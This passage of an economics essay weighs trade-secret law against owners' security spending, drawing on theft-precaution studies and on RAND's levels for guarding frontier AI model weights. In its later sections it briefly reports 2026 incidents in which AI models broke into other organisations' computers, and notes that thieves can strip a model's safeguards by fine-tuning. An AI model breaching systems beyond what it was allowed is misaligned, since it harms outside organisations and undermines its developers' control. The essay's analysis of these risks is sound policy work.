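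An international comparison would also be hard to interpret. Lemley cites Hideo Nakoshi's explanation for why Japan went so long without a trade-secret statute. Japanese companies often employed people for life, so few employees left with secrets, and a culture of trust made formal confidentiality agreements awkward. Lifetime employment could be an expensive substitute for legal protection, much like Lichtman's share options. It could equally have developed for other reasons and made a statute seem unnecessary. Comparing Japanese and American security budgets would not show which explanation is right, and it would leave out the cost of keeping people in the wrong jobs. A better test would track the same firms' security spending, hiring, division of work and technology licensing before and after a change in the law.

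## What the economics of crime says about victims' precautions

If trade-secret law leads owners to spend less on security, society gains only if that security was worth less to society than it cost. The contest between owner and snooper is one reason to think it was, and competition between owners may be another. A good lock can protect one house by sending the burglar next door, which doesn't benefit the neighbourhood as a whole. But locks can also make burglary less profitable in general. Neighbours then benefit without paying, so owners buy too few locks.

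Economists who study burglary and car theft have worked out when each of these happens. Unlike researchers who study trade secrets, they also have counts of thefts before and after a precaution came into use.

### Safes and iron bars

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, models theft without police or courts, so households must rely on their own precautions. The model has many identical households and many identical thieves, who keep stealing until another theft is not worth the effort. A thief choosing a house can see some precautions, such as iron bars on the windows, but discovers others, such as a safe, only once inside.

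Precautions can have three effects in this model:

- Theft reduction: a thief who gets in takes less.
- Displacement, which Shavell calls diversion: a thief who sees the precaution picks another house.
- General deterrence: when many households take the precaution, theft pays less and thieves do less of it. (This deterrence comes from the precautions and not from the law.)

A single household ignores general deterrence, because one house among thousands makes no noticeable difference to how well burglary pays. Households acting together ignore displacement, because they would only be sending thieves to each other. The benefits that count therefore depend on whose interest is at stake:

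| Whose interest | Benefits that count |
|---|---|
| One household, hidden precaution | Theft reduction |
| One household, visible precaution | Theft reduction and displacement |
| All households together | Theft reduction and general deterrence |
| Everyone, including thieves | General deterrence |

The last row leaves out theft reduction because Shavell treats stolen goods as a transfer. On this view, society loses only the money that victims spend on precautions and the effort that thieves put into stealing.

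A made-up example shows how far these interests can diverge. Suppose burglars break into 5% of houses a year and take $2,000 each time, so each household expects to lose $100 a year. A safe costs $40 a year and cuts the haul to $1,400. A single household would save only $30 a year by buying one (5% of $600), so it does not. If every household had a safe, burglary would pay less, and suppose the rate fell to 3% as a result. Each household would then expect to lose $42 a year, for a total of $82 including the safe, instead of $100 without one.

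But society would still spend more on the safes than it saved. They prevent two burglaries a year per 100 houses. Each would have taken $1,400 to $2,000 worth of the burglar's effort, since a burglar keeps going until the effort equals the haul. At an average of $1,700, that saves $34 per household. If a safe cost $32, society would gain from it, but no household would buy one on its own.

In symbols, a household that spends x loses s(x) if a thief enters, which happens with probability p(x) when all households spend the same. A prime marks the change from one more dollar of spending. The best level of spending satisfies:

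- One household, hidden precaution: −p(x) × s′(x) = 1
- All households together: −p′(x) × s(x) − p(x) × s′(x) = 1
- Society: −p′(x) × s(x) = 1

Households acting together always want more protection than is best for society, because they count both the smaller loss from each theft and the fall in the number of thefts, while society gains only from the second. Shavell finds that a single household whose precautions are hidden may buy too much protection or too little. His equations imply that households buy too little hidden protection if a 1% fall in the haul reduces the number of thefts by more than 1%, and too much if it reduces thefts by less than that.

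Visible precautions displace crime to other targets, which can lead to much more waste. Suppose iron bars cost $60 a year and cut the chance of burglary from 5% to 1% for the only house on the street that has them. The owner's expected losses fall by $80 a year, so he buys the bars. Once every house has bars, burglars have no easier target, and the chance falls only to 4%. Each household now pays $60 to save $20, but nobody wants to be the first to take the bars down.

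In Shavell's model, even visible precautions can be too rare if general deterrence is strong enough. He suggests that the state could subsidise precautions that are too rare and tax those that are too common, but he sees practical obstacles, since officials can't easily monitor whether people lock their doors. Owners also have a reason to advertise hidden precautions, for example with a window sticker naming the car's alarm, because this sends thieves elsewhere.

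### Which losses count

In *Private Security and the Public Safety* (1978), the economist Charles Clotfelter had already pointed out that a single victim's incentives can differ from those of victims as a group. According to Shavell, Clotfelter judged precautions by the welfare of victims, so he counted stolen goods as a loss and left out the thieves' effort. By that standard, the $40 safe is worth buying for everyone.

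Treating theft as a transfer is reasonable for cash, but less so when the crime destroys value. Shavell notes that thieves may damage what they take or sell it to people who value it less than the owner did. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) reports that more than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico happen at gunpoint. Preventing one of these spares the victim a danger that brings the thief no equal benefit. The more harm a theft does beyond moving property, the more a precaution is worth, and the less Shavell's objection to theft reduction applies.

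Victims can also spend too little on precautions because other people bear part of their loss. Simon Field, a researcher at the British Home Office, estimated that car theft cost the United States $6 billion in 1985, or about $45 per car. People bore most of this cost through insurance premiums and government spending, so an owner who bought better security would save very little. Field calculated that society would benefit from spending a few hundred dollars per car on built-in security, and argued for compulsory standards.

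### A tracker that thieves could not see

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, it starts sending a signal that the police can follow. American cars with Lojack carried no sticker, so thieves could not tell which cars had it. Buying Lojack improved an owner's chance of recovering a stolen car but did not make that car less likely to be stolen.

The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used this to isolate the benefit to other people. If car theft fell after Lojack arrived in a city, the fall was an effect on car owners in general and not a special advantage of the buyers. Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994, so they could compare theft rates as different places got it at different times. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National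 Bureau of Economic Research, car theft fell by 50% in Boston after Lojack's introduction, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. (These are simple falls over time, so other changes may have contributed.)

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt 1998) studied Lojack, a hidden transmitter used to track stolen cars. It found little sign that Lojack pushed thieves toward other places or other crimes. Car theft fell in the central cities and, by less, in the rest of the state, and other crimes did not change appreciably. The paper estimated that in high-crime areas, one more Lojack brought society fifteen times what it cost. The buyer received less than 10% of that benefit and the rest went to people who had not paid, which is a good reason to expect too few sales.

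Gonzalez-Navarro reads the American estimates as a 60% fall in theft when only 2% of cars had a tracker. Such a large effect is plausible because a professional thief steals many cars. One who steals 50 a year at random has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, which could lead the police to a garage of other stolen cars.

### The same tracker, advertised

In Mexico, Lojack became a visible precaution because thieves could recognise the car models that had it, even though they could not see the transmitter. Ford agreed to be Lojack's only customer for a time and fitted it to every new car of certain models in four states, starting in Jalisco in 2001. Ford's distributors advertised which models had it.

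Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier theft rate, allowing for local trends and the age of the car. Comparing the Lojack states with other states would have been misleading if thieves had moved from one to the other.

Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. But in states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, from 42 a year to about 64, which offset 18% of the reduction. In the nearest states, within about 320 kilometres, the risk of theft for these models rose by 156%. Thieves seem to have wanted particular models, probably for parts, and to have gone where those models were unprotected.

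He found no clear displacement to other models, but he couldn't rule it out, because there were far more of those cars and the estimate is imprecise. Within the Lojack states, the central estimate is 298 fewer thefts of other models a year, but the margin of error also includes an increase larger than the 119 thefts avoided. The 18% therefore includes only the displacement he could detect, and total displacement could have been higher.

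The distribution of benefits was almost the reverse of the American one. Most of the measurable gain went to owners of the protected cars, and owners of similar cars in other states were worse off. The protected owners paid nothing extra for the first year, because Ford bought the device and charged the same price for the car nationwide. After that, the service cost about $100 a year, and only 60% kept it.

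This accidentally made Lojack partly hidden again, because thieves could not tell which owners had renewed. Theft was still down 44% in the second year, compared with 51% in the first. If thieves treated all these cars alike, about 40% of the second-year protection went to owners who had stopped paying for it. The result fits the American evidence that a few trackers protect many cars, though thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

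### Security that every new car must have

An engine immobiliser prevents a car from starting without its key, which stops thieves from hot-wiring it. The European Union adopted a rule in 1995 that made the device compulsory in new cars from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) followed 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers made the immobilizer standard in different models in different years, which let the researchers compare otherwise similar cars made before and after the change. They adjusted for the car's model, age and year of manufacture, and for the overall level of car theft each year.

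The working-paper version of *The engine immobiliser* estimates that the theft rate was 72% lower for cars with an engine immobiliser. Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate rose by 26%. The estimated net fall, after allowing for this displacement, was 46%. These figures are slightly misleading because they are differences in logarithms reported as percentages. Converted properly, a difference of 0.46 is a fall of about 37%, and 0.26 is a rise of about 30%. The published version (2016) gives a net fall of 40%.

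Immobilisers are invisible from the street, but thieves could often guess which cars had them. Dutch licence plates reveal roughly how old a car is, and some models changed shape when the device became standard. Cars made just before the device became standard looked almost the same as protected ones, and thieves stole fewer of them than of older cars. Owners without the device may therefore have benefited slightly, but van Ours and Vollaard could not rule out other explanations.

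People who had not paid for an immobiliser were therefore mostly worse off at first. The harm to them shrank as owners scrapped their old cars, because a compulsory device eventually leaves thieves with few unprotected targets. Van Ours and Vollaard also looked at motorcycle theft. It had been falling since at least 1995, so thieves probably had not switched to motorcycles in large numbers.

The saving was large compared with the cost. By the published estimate, preventing one theft requires fitting 34 cars at €50 each, for a total of €1,700. The working paper cites estimates of about €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a vehicle theft.

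Immobilisers seem to be a good investment, yet too few drivers demanded them without a law. Van Ours and Vollaard found that the benefit to other owners was too small to explain this shortfall. They think people are bad at preparing for rare events. An American household experiences a vehicle theft about once every 170 years on average. Shavell's explanation for underinvestment is different, because the households in his model calculate perfectly and ignore only their effect on others.

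The immobiliser worked best against casual thieves. Its effect was about twice as large for the cheapest cars, which joyriders tended to take, as for the others. Professionals could steal the keys or tow the car away, and after about ten years some learned to reprogram the car's electronics. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that thefts of cars with immobilisers in the United States fell by 80% relative to a matched control group. Some of that difference could be displacement, if thieves turned to the cars in the control group.

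### Burglary-proof windows

Since 1999, the Netherlands has required burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, compared homes built just before and just after the rule took effect. The yearly burglary rate was 1.1% in the older homes and 0.8% in the newer ones, a drop they estimated at 26%. They judged that the benefits to society probably exceeded the costs, even though the rule applied to safe and dangerous neighbourhoods alike.

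An article on the economics site VoxEU reports no evidence that burglars moved to less protected homes, or switched to stealing bicycles or stealing from cars. However, the abstract of the working-paper version calls the evidence on harm to older homes ambiguous. It suggests that burglars also avoided older homes right next to the new ones, which would benefit those neighbours for free. It is therefore unclear whether people who had not paid for the windows gained or lost on balance.

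The rule had no significant effect on attempted burglaries, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Regulation of Built-In Home Security (Netherlands)*. Burglars apparently kept trying and failed more often. In Shavell's terms, this is mainly theft reduction, which he would not count as a gain to society unless it eventually made burglars give up. But most people would count it, because a burglary also leaves residents with a broken door and the fear of another burglary, neither of which benefits the burglar.

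### Punishing the thieves of careless victims less

Governments could also encourage precautions through criminal law. Someone who steals an unlocked car ordinarily cannot use the owner's carelessness as a defence. In 1994, the law professor Alon Harel argued that criminal law should take victims' fault into account, much as accident law can reduce the compensation of an injured person who was partly to blame. In 1995, he and Omri Ben-Shahar published an economic analysis of victims' incentives to protect themselves.

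Suppose the sentence for stealing a car is two years if the owner locked it and one year if not. Unlocked cars become more attractive to thieves, so owners have more reason to lock them. One could also argue that the difference is fair, because everyone pays for the police and careless people use more than their share of police time.

One objection is that owners already have a good reason to lock their cars, since they risk losing them. This is convincing for uninsured owners, but much less so if Field is right that insurers and the government bear most of the cost. A more serious objection is that the shorter sentence also weakens deterrence, which is a bad trade if few owners respond by locking their cars.

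Lighter sentences for robbing careless victims would also be poorly suited to encouraging hidden precautions. They work by steering thieves towards those victims, and thieves can't respond to differences they can't see. Yet the American Lojack results suggest that hidden precautions may be the ones most in need of encouragement. Owners already have a reason to buy visible precautions, which divert thieves to other victims, and the lighter sentences could push them into buying too many.

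Supporters can answer that displacement is sometimes useful. People who would suffer most from a crime have the most reason to protect themselves, so moving a theft from a careful victim to a careless one may reduce the total harm. But some people take few precautions because they can't afford them. Dutch owners of old cars probably lost less money per theft than owners of new ones, though they may have found it harder to replace the car.

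Many people also object to blaming victims at all, especially for violent crimes. A thief who takes an unlocked car has behaved as badly as one who breaks the lock, and if the owner's carelessness reduced the sentence, a court would have to spend part of the trial on the owner's habits. The Dutch rules on windows and immobilisers avoided these difficulties because they increased security without reducing anyone's sentence. Officials could enforce them by inspecting a window or an engine, but similar rules would not work for habits such as locking up.

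### When a precaution is wasteful

A precaution is wasteful if it costs more than it saves everyone combined. Owners' decisions to buy a precaution are poor evidence of whether it is wasteful, since American drivers had too little reason to buy Lojack and the households in the iron-bars example had too much reason to buy bars.

A precaution's effect on other people depends heavily on whether thieves can tell who is protected. The same transmitter mostly benefited strangers when thieves had to guess which cars had it, but harmed some strangers when Ford advertised it. Still, a visible precaution isn't necessarily wasteful. Even in Mexico, the displacement that Gonzalez-Navarro could measure was less than a fifth of the reduction in thefts. Immobilisers also reduced car theft substantially, after allowing for thieves' move to older cars.

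Displacement also requires another target that is nearly as good. Thieves who wanted parts for a particular Ford could find the same model in the next state. When nearly every target has a precaution, thieves have fewer alternatives, so making it compulsory can reduce crime overall rather than only protect the owners who adopt it.

The price and the kind of harm also matter. Immobilisers were cheap compared with the losses they prevented, and they worked for years before thieves found a way around them. These studies probably make security in general look better than it is, because they cover devices that worked unusually well. As of 2013, van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms, though very popular, reduce burglary by themselves.

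A precaution is most likely to be wasteful if it is expensive, visible and easy to get around, protects only some targets, and guards against theft that mainly moves property from one person to another. It is most likely to be worth more than its owner will pay if thieves can't tell who has it, or if the theft would harm people besides the owner.

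## How well frontier weights are guarded

The neglect objection assumes that developers protect their weights less well than they should. Testing that assumption requires knowing how good their protection is, what better protection would cost, and whether thieves have breached it. There is little public evidence on these questions, and most of it comes from the developers or from RAND.

### RAND's five levels

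RAND created a scale for weight security in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and staging armed break-ins. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and the experts judged how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic defences.

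The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds defences against methods that only stronger attackers can use.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Not specified |
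| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a ban on personal devices near the weights | 4 |
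| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

The same state can appear in both of the last two rows. The top states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. A developer therefore needs to guess how badly a state wants the developer's weights, as well as how skilled the state's hackers are.

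In the earlier model of an owner's choice, each extra dollar of security reduced the chance of theft a little. Spending on weight security probably doesn't reduce the risk so steadily. RAND points out that strong software defences do not make up for weak physical security, and that a thief can ignore a well-guarded server if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A developer could spend a lot and barely reduce the chance of theft until it closes the last easy route.

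States also face different costs from other thieves. A state that already has the tools for a break-in can reuse them, so its next attack costs much less than buying new ones, such as $500,000 for a previously unknown flaw in the Chrome browser. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. A developer can't count on deterring such an attacker by making one theft expensive.

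The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be cut to "the low tens", which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and a developer could adopt every SL4 measure without being safe from the attackers that level is meant to stop.

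### What the higher levels cost

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns the third level into a standard set of 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls cover 31 methods of attack that are highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them gradually within six to twelve months, but this does not show how long any developer has taken.

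Neither RAND's summary of the framework nor its 2024 discussion of the five levels gives a dollar figure, but in the discussion RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. For SL5, a developer would have to severely restrict access to the weights and rethink how it builds data centres, and some of this work could take years. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from national-security agencies to reach it.

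Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern for research know-how. Most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower security levels, but the top two would probably change how the whole organisation works. They expect securing weights to interfere less with productivity than securing know-how, because weights are easier to isolate.

Slower research could therefore cost a developer more than guards or equipment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, in which staff ran workloads in isolated environments to learn how much productivity they would lose. The roadmap does not give the result, and the test mostly left out physical security. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to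 run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future, which suggests that at least some of the lost productivity was tolerable.

A few published figures give a rough sense of scale, although none of them is the price of reaching a particular level:

- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.
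- OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. The monitors look for data theft, but also for other dangerous behaviour by the models.
- Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate an incident in July 2026, when its own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

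Assuming each of the 150 engineers cost Anthropic $500,000 a year and spent three months on the work, it would have cost about $19 million, less than 1% of the $2 billion that GPT-5 reportedly cost to develop. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it excludes the value of whatever the engineers would otherwise have built. Anthropic also paused work on most new product features.

### What developers claim, and who has checked

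The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

Anthropic protects its most powerful models under ASL-3, its own standard, which differs from RAND's SL3. It hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" sounds closer to SL3 than to SL5, but Anthropic doesn't tie the claim to RAND's scale, so the comparison is loose. The company withholds some details from its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping thieves. Its full-time employees,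 its board and a trust that oversees the company can read the complete version.

OpenAI's August 2026 announcements describe new security measures but do not specify which attackers its weights could withstand. The company now isolates risky workloads more strictly from the internet and has reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI is "further controlling access to model weights", but gives no details. On 18 August, a significant number of research workloads were still on hold because they had not met the new standard.

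These two companies may not be typical. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) write that competitive pressure and inconsistent practice raise doubts about self-regulation. They expect security to remain uneven if developers choose their own standards.

Outsiders have examined the recent incidents more closely than the protection of weights. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, separately investigated why the models had misbehaved. Anthropic plans to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. Such reviews can reveal weaknesses in a company's systems, but they are not meant to test whether a spy or an employee could steal the weights. Neither company cited an outside audit of that question in its August announcements.

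Auditors may not yet have an agreed way to judge how well frontier weights are guarded. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and other fields what AI security most needs. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this interest had shaped the recommendations.

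A developer at SL3 would already have hired an elite outside team to attack its systems. That helps the developer find weaknesses, but the public learns little unless someone publishes the results.

### The record of thefts

No theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public by December 2025, apart from the leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident, in which the models themselves gained access to other organisations' computers.

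The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of good security. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that weights are well guarded. Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers each face a 5% chance of theft every year, and half of all thefts become public. The chance that the public hears of no theft in three years is 0.975¹⁵, or about 68%. If the yearly risk were only 1%, the chance would be about 93%. The public would probably hear of no theft in either case, so a clean record does little to show which risk is closer to the truth.

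A company can also miss an incident for months. The earliest of Anthropic's recent incidents took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of U.S. Rep. Casar that summarised Anthropic's own account. Anthropic started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incident happened in a third party's test environment, and Anthropic says that its own internal security did not contribute, so the delay doesn't show that the company would miss a thief on the servers that hold its weights. But it is a reason not to treat a lack of reported incidents as proof that none has occurred.

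### What moved spending in 2026

Anthropic began its largest security effort in early April, before it knew of the incidents it later disclosed. The company says it did so because its model Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous AI agents, and its infrastructure was growing faster than its defences. Security took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most of the teams reassigned to this work had met their security targets by early summer.

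After the incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also moved staff to security, and says the work came at great cost and delayed frontier research. The company named two triggers, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. But according to Fortune, it told reporters the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)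 reports that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening as models become more capable.

Both companies say they raised security because their models had become more capable, and both strengthened it further after a visible failure. Neither mentions trade-secret law. This is some evidence that other factors matter more to their security budgets, but a company is unlikely to announce that it spends less on security because it can rely on the courts. The federal right to sue dates from 2016, so it can't explain why spending rose in 2026, though it could still be keeping budgets lower than they would be without it.

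Some of the new measures protect against both thieves and misbehaving models. Blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder for a model to reach the internet and for a hacker to send the weights out. A developer would want to contain its models even if a court could fully compensate it for stolen weights. The substitution premise is therefore less plausible for these measures than for precautions that guard only against people, such as checks on employees. For the same reason, only part of the cost of the August measures should count as spending on weight security.

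### Whether developers spend too little

RAND warned in 2024 that if AI became much more capable within a few years, adequate security would require far more investment than developers seemed likely to make. Anthropic's claim of protection against "most attackers" suggests that its weights may still be vulnerable to the strongest ones. But a developer that is vulnerable to some attackers may still be spending enough, since further security could cost more than the losses it would prevent.

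Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 costs a developer $300 million a year, including lost research time, and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the move saves it only $100 million a year, so it stays at SL3. Whether this is a mistake for society depends on what outsiders would lose:

| Outsiders' loss from a theft | Yearly saving to developer and outsiders | Yearly cost of SL4 | Is SL4 worth it for society? |
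|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $200 million | $300 million | No |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $300 million | Yes |

An outside observer would see the same developer at the same security level in both rows. RAND's scale can't show which row is closer to the truth, and RAND says that the levels alone do not imply how much security a developer needs. Gekker and colleagues lean towards the second row. They call for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially, though they base this on expert judgement, not a measurement of costs and benefits. Part of the problem with SL5 in 2024 was that a developer could not buy the necessary protection at any price.

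Even if developers spend too little on security, trade-secret law may not be the reason. Developers racing rivals may not want to slow their research, and they have little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits outsiders. Courts can rarely reach the best state hackers, so the gap between present security and what would stop them is particularly weak evidence that the law causes underspending.

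SL3 would be a better place to look for an effect of the law, because many SL3 attackers, such as disgruntled employees and rival companies, are within reach of the courts. If strong remedies make developers careless, they should be slowest to adopt the controls against these attackers. Researchers could test this by comparing which of RAND's 262 controls each developer had adopted before and after a change in trade-secret law, but developers' public statements are not detailed enough to show this.

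## Is weight security wasteful or a public good?

A developer sets its security budget based on what it would lose from a theft, but whether that budget is wasteful depends on what society would lose. If society would lose less than the developer, the developer spends too much, and a law that lets it spend less is an improvement. If society would lose more, the developer already spends too little, and the law gives it a reason to spend even less.

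### From the owner's loss to society's

Society's loss from a theft is the owner's loss, minus whatever the thief and the thief's customers gain, plus the harm to everyone else. Suppose a theft costs a developer $1 billion in profit. A rival that runs the stolen model might collect $600 million of that profit, and customers might save $150 million through lower prices. If nobody else is harmed, society loses $250 million. But if someone also uses the model for cyberattacks that cost outsiders $3.75 billion, society loses $4 billion.

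Whether the rival's gain should count depends on who is judging. A government that cares only about its own citizens would ignore the profits of a foreign thief, so it would want more protection against foreign companies than against domestic ones, even if the stolen model did no damage. The $250 million also does not include the effect of a weaker incentive to train new models.

In the baseline example, a theft costs the owner $1,000 million, and without trade-secret law the owner spends $50 million a year on security. The table applies the same formula to society's loss. Total cost is security spending plus society's expected loss. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

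| Society's loss from a theft | Best spending for society | Chance of theft at that spending | Total cost at that spending | Total cost if the owner spends 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20 | 12% | 50 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6% | 110 | 110 |
| 4,000 | 110 | 3% | 230 | 290 |

The owner's budget wastes $15 million a year in the top row but is too small in the bottom row, which costs society $60 million a year. The first $20 million is worth spending in every row, so the disagreement is only about the rest.

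In the same example, trade-secret law lets the owner cut its security budget by $30 million a year, and the chance of theft rises from 1.5% to 3%. Society gains from this only if a theft would cost it less than $2 billion, which is twice the owner's loss.

### The case for a public good

Protection against misuse of a stolen model is a public good, because it benefits hospitals, power companies and other possible victims who never pay the developer for it.

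A thief can remove the safeguards that a developer trained into its model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that when anyone can download a model's weights, users can strip out its safeguards with little cost or effort by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards this way by accident. A thief can alter stolen weights in the same way.

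These safeguards may be important. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would provide such help, so the expected harm remains very uncertain. A thief who removed the safeguards would have a version of the model that the company had been unwilling to sell. Bengio and colleagues also report that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations, which shows that attackers want this kind of help but that some can get it without stealing weights.

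Theft can also strengthen a hostile state, and legal terms are unlikely to restrain such a state. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes despite a licence that prohibited this. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority in AI security. A developer can't charge its country's citizens for the military advantage it preserves by guarding its weights.

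Finally, theft could speed up the race between developers. A company that is a year ahead can use some of that time for testing. If a rival steals its weights, the company has a commercial reason to release its next model sooner, and people outside both companies bear some of the risk. This argument is more speculative than the other two, because the company may not discover the theft and may already have been racing as fast as it could.

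Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a related problem in which a company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Here too, the supplier may invest too little in safety because its fees do not reflect the full benefit. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophes. The supplier can at least bargain with the firms that benefit from its spending, whereas a developer guarding its weights has no dealings with most of the people it protects.

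### The case for a limited loss

The harm from a theft may be limited because similar models soon become available for free. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A thief who takes a closed model therefore gets its abilities some months early, and only the harm done in those months is due to the theft.

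The best security budget for society depends heavily on the lag between a theft and the appearance of an equally capable open model. Suppose a theft costs society $250 million, plus $200 million from misuse for each month of the lag. With a lag of 5 months, society loses $1,250 million and the best budget in the baseline example is $57 million, close to the owner's $50 million. With a lag of 22 months, society loses $4,650 million and the best budget is $119 million.

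This argument needs an up-to-date estimate of the lag for dangerous abilities in particular, and Epoch's estimate is old. In the following year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. The early months may also be the most harmful, because potential victims have not yet improved their defences. The lag depends partly on policy. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. If developers did this, the most dangerous models would stay closed for longer, and guarding them would become more valuable.

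A stolen model also loses value quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold every year. At that rate, a theft that saves a rival $100 million in training costs today would save it $25 million next year and about $6 million the year after.

Ord's more distinctive argument concerns inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. Newer models often give better answers when they do more of it. Ord's rule of thumb is that a 100-fold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in the computing used for its initial training. A thief avoids the cost of training a stolen model but still has to pay for inference, so theft saves less if the model relies on heavy inference instead of heavy training. If many people use such a model, inference could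 cost much more than the training.

Ord makes this claim for a scenario in which training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while inference at the point of use grows a hundredfold. That condition does not seem to have held. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more computing power in initial training was still improving models, alongside gains from inference.

Developers can also use inference to improve the weights themselves, which Ord discusses separately. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played thousands of games against itself, searching many moves ahead, and then trained on the results so that its quick judgements came closer to those it reached by searching. Anyone who stole the improved weights would have benefited from that search without paying for the computation.

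Even where inference is expensive, the cost mainly limits thieves who want to serve many customers. Ord notes that a user can spend a thousand times the normal amount on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else. A group planning a single attack could do the same, and a large state may have plenty of its own computers. High inference costs may therefore reduce the developer's loss from theft more than the harm to outsiders, which would weaken the developer's reasons for security more than society's. A model's ageing could have the same effect, because an old model can still help an attacker after customers have lost interest in it.

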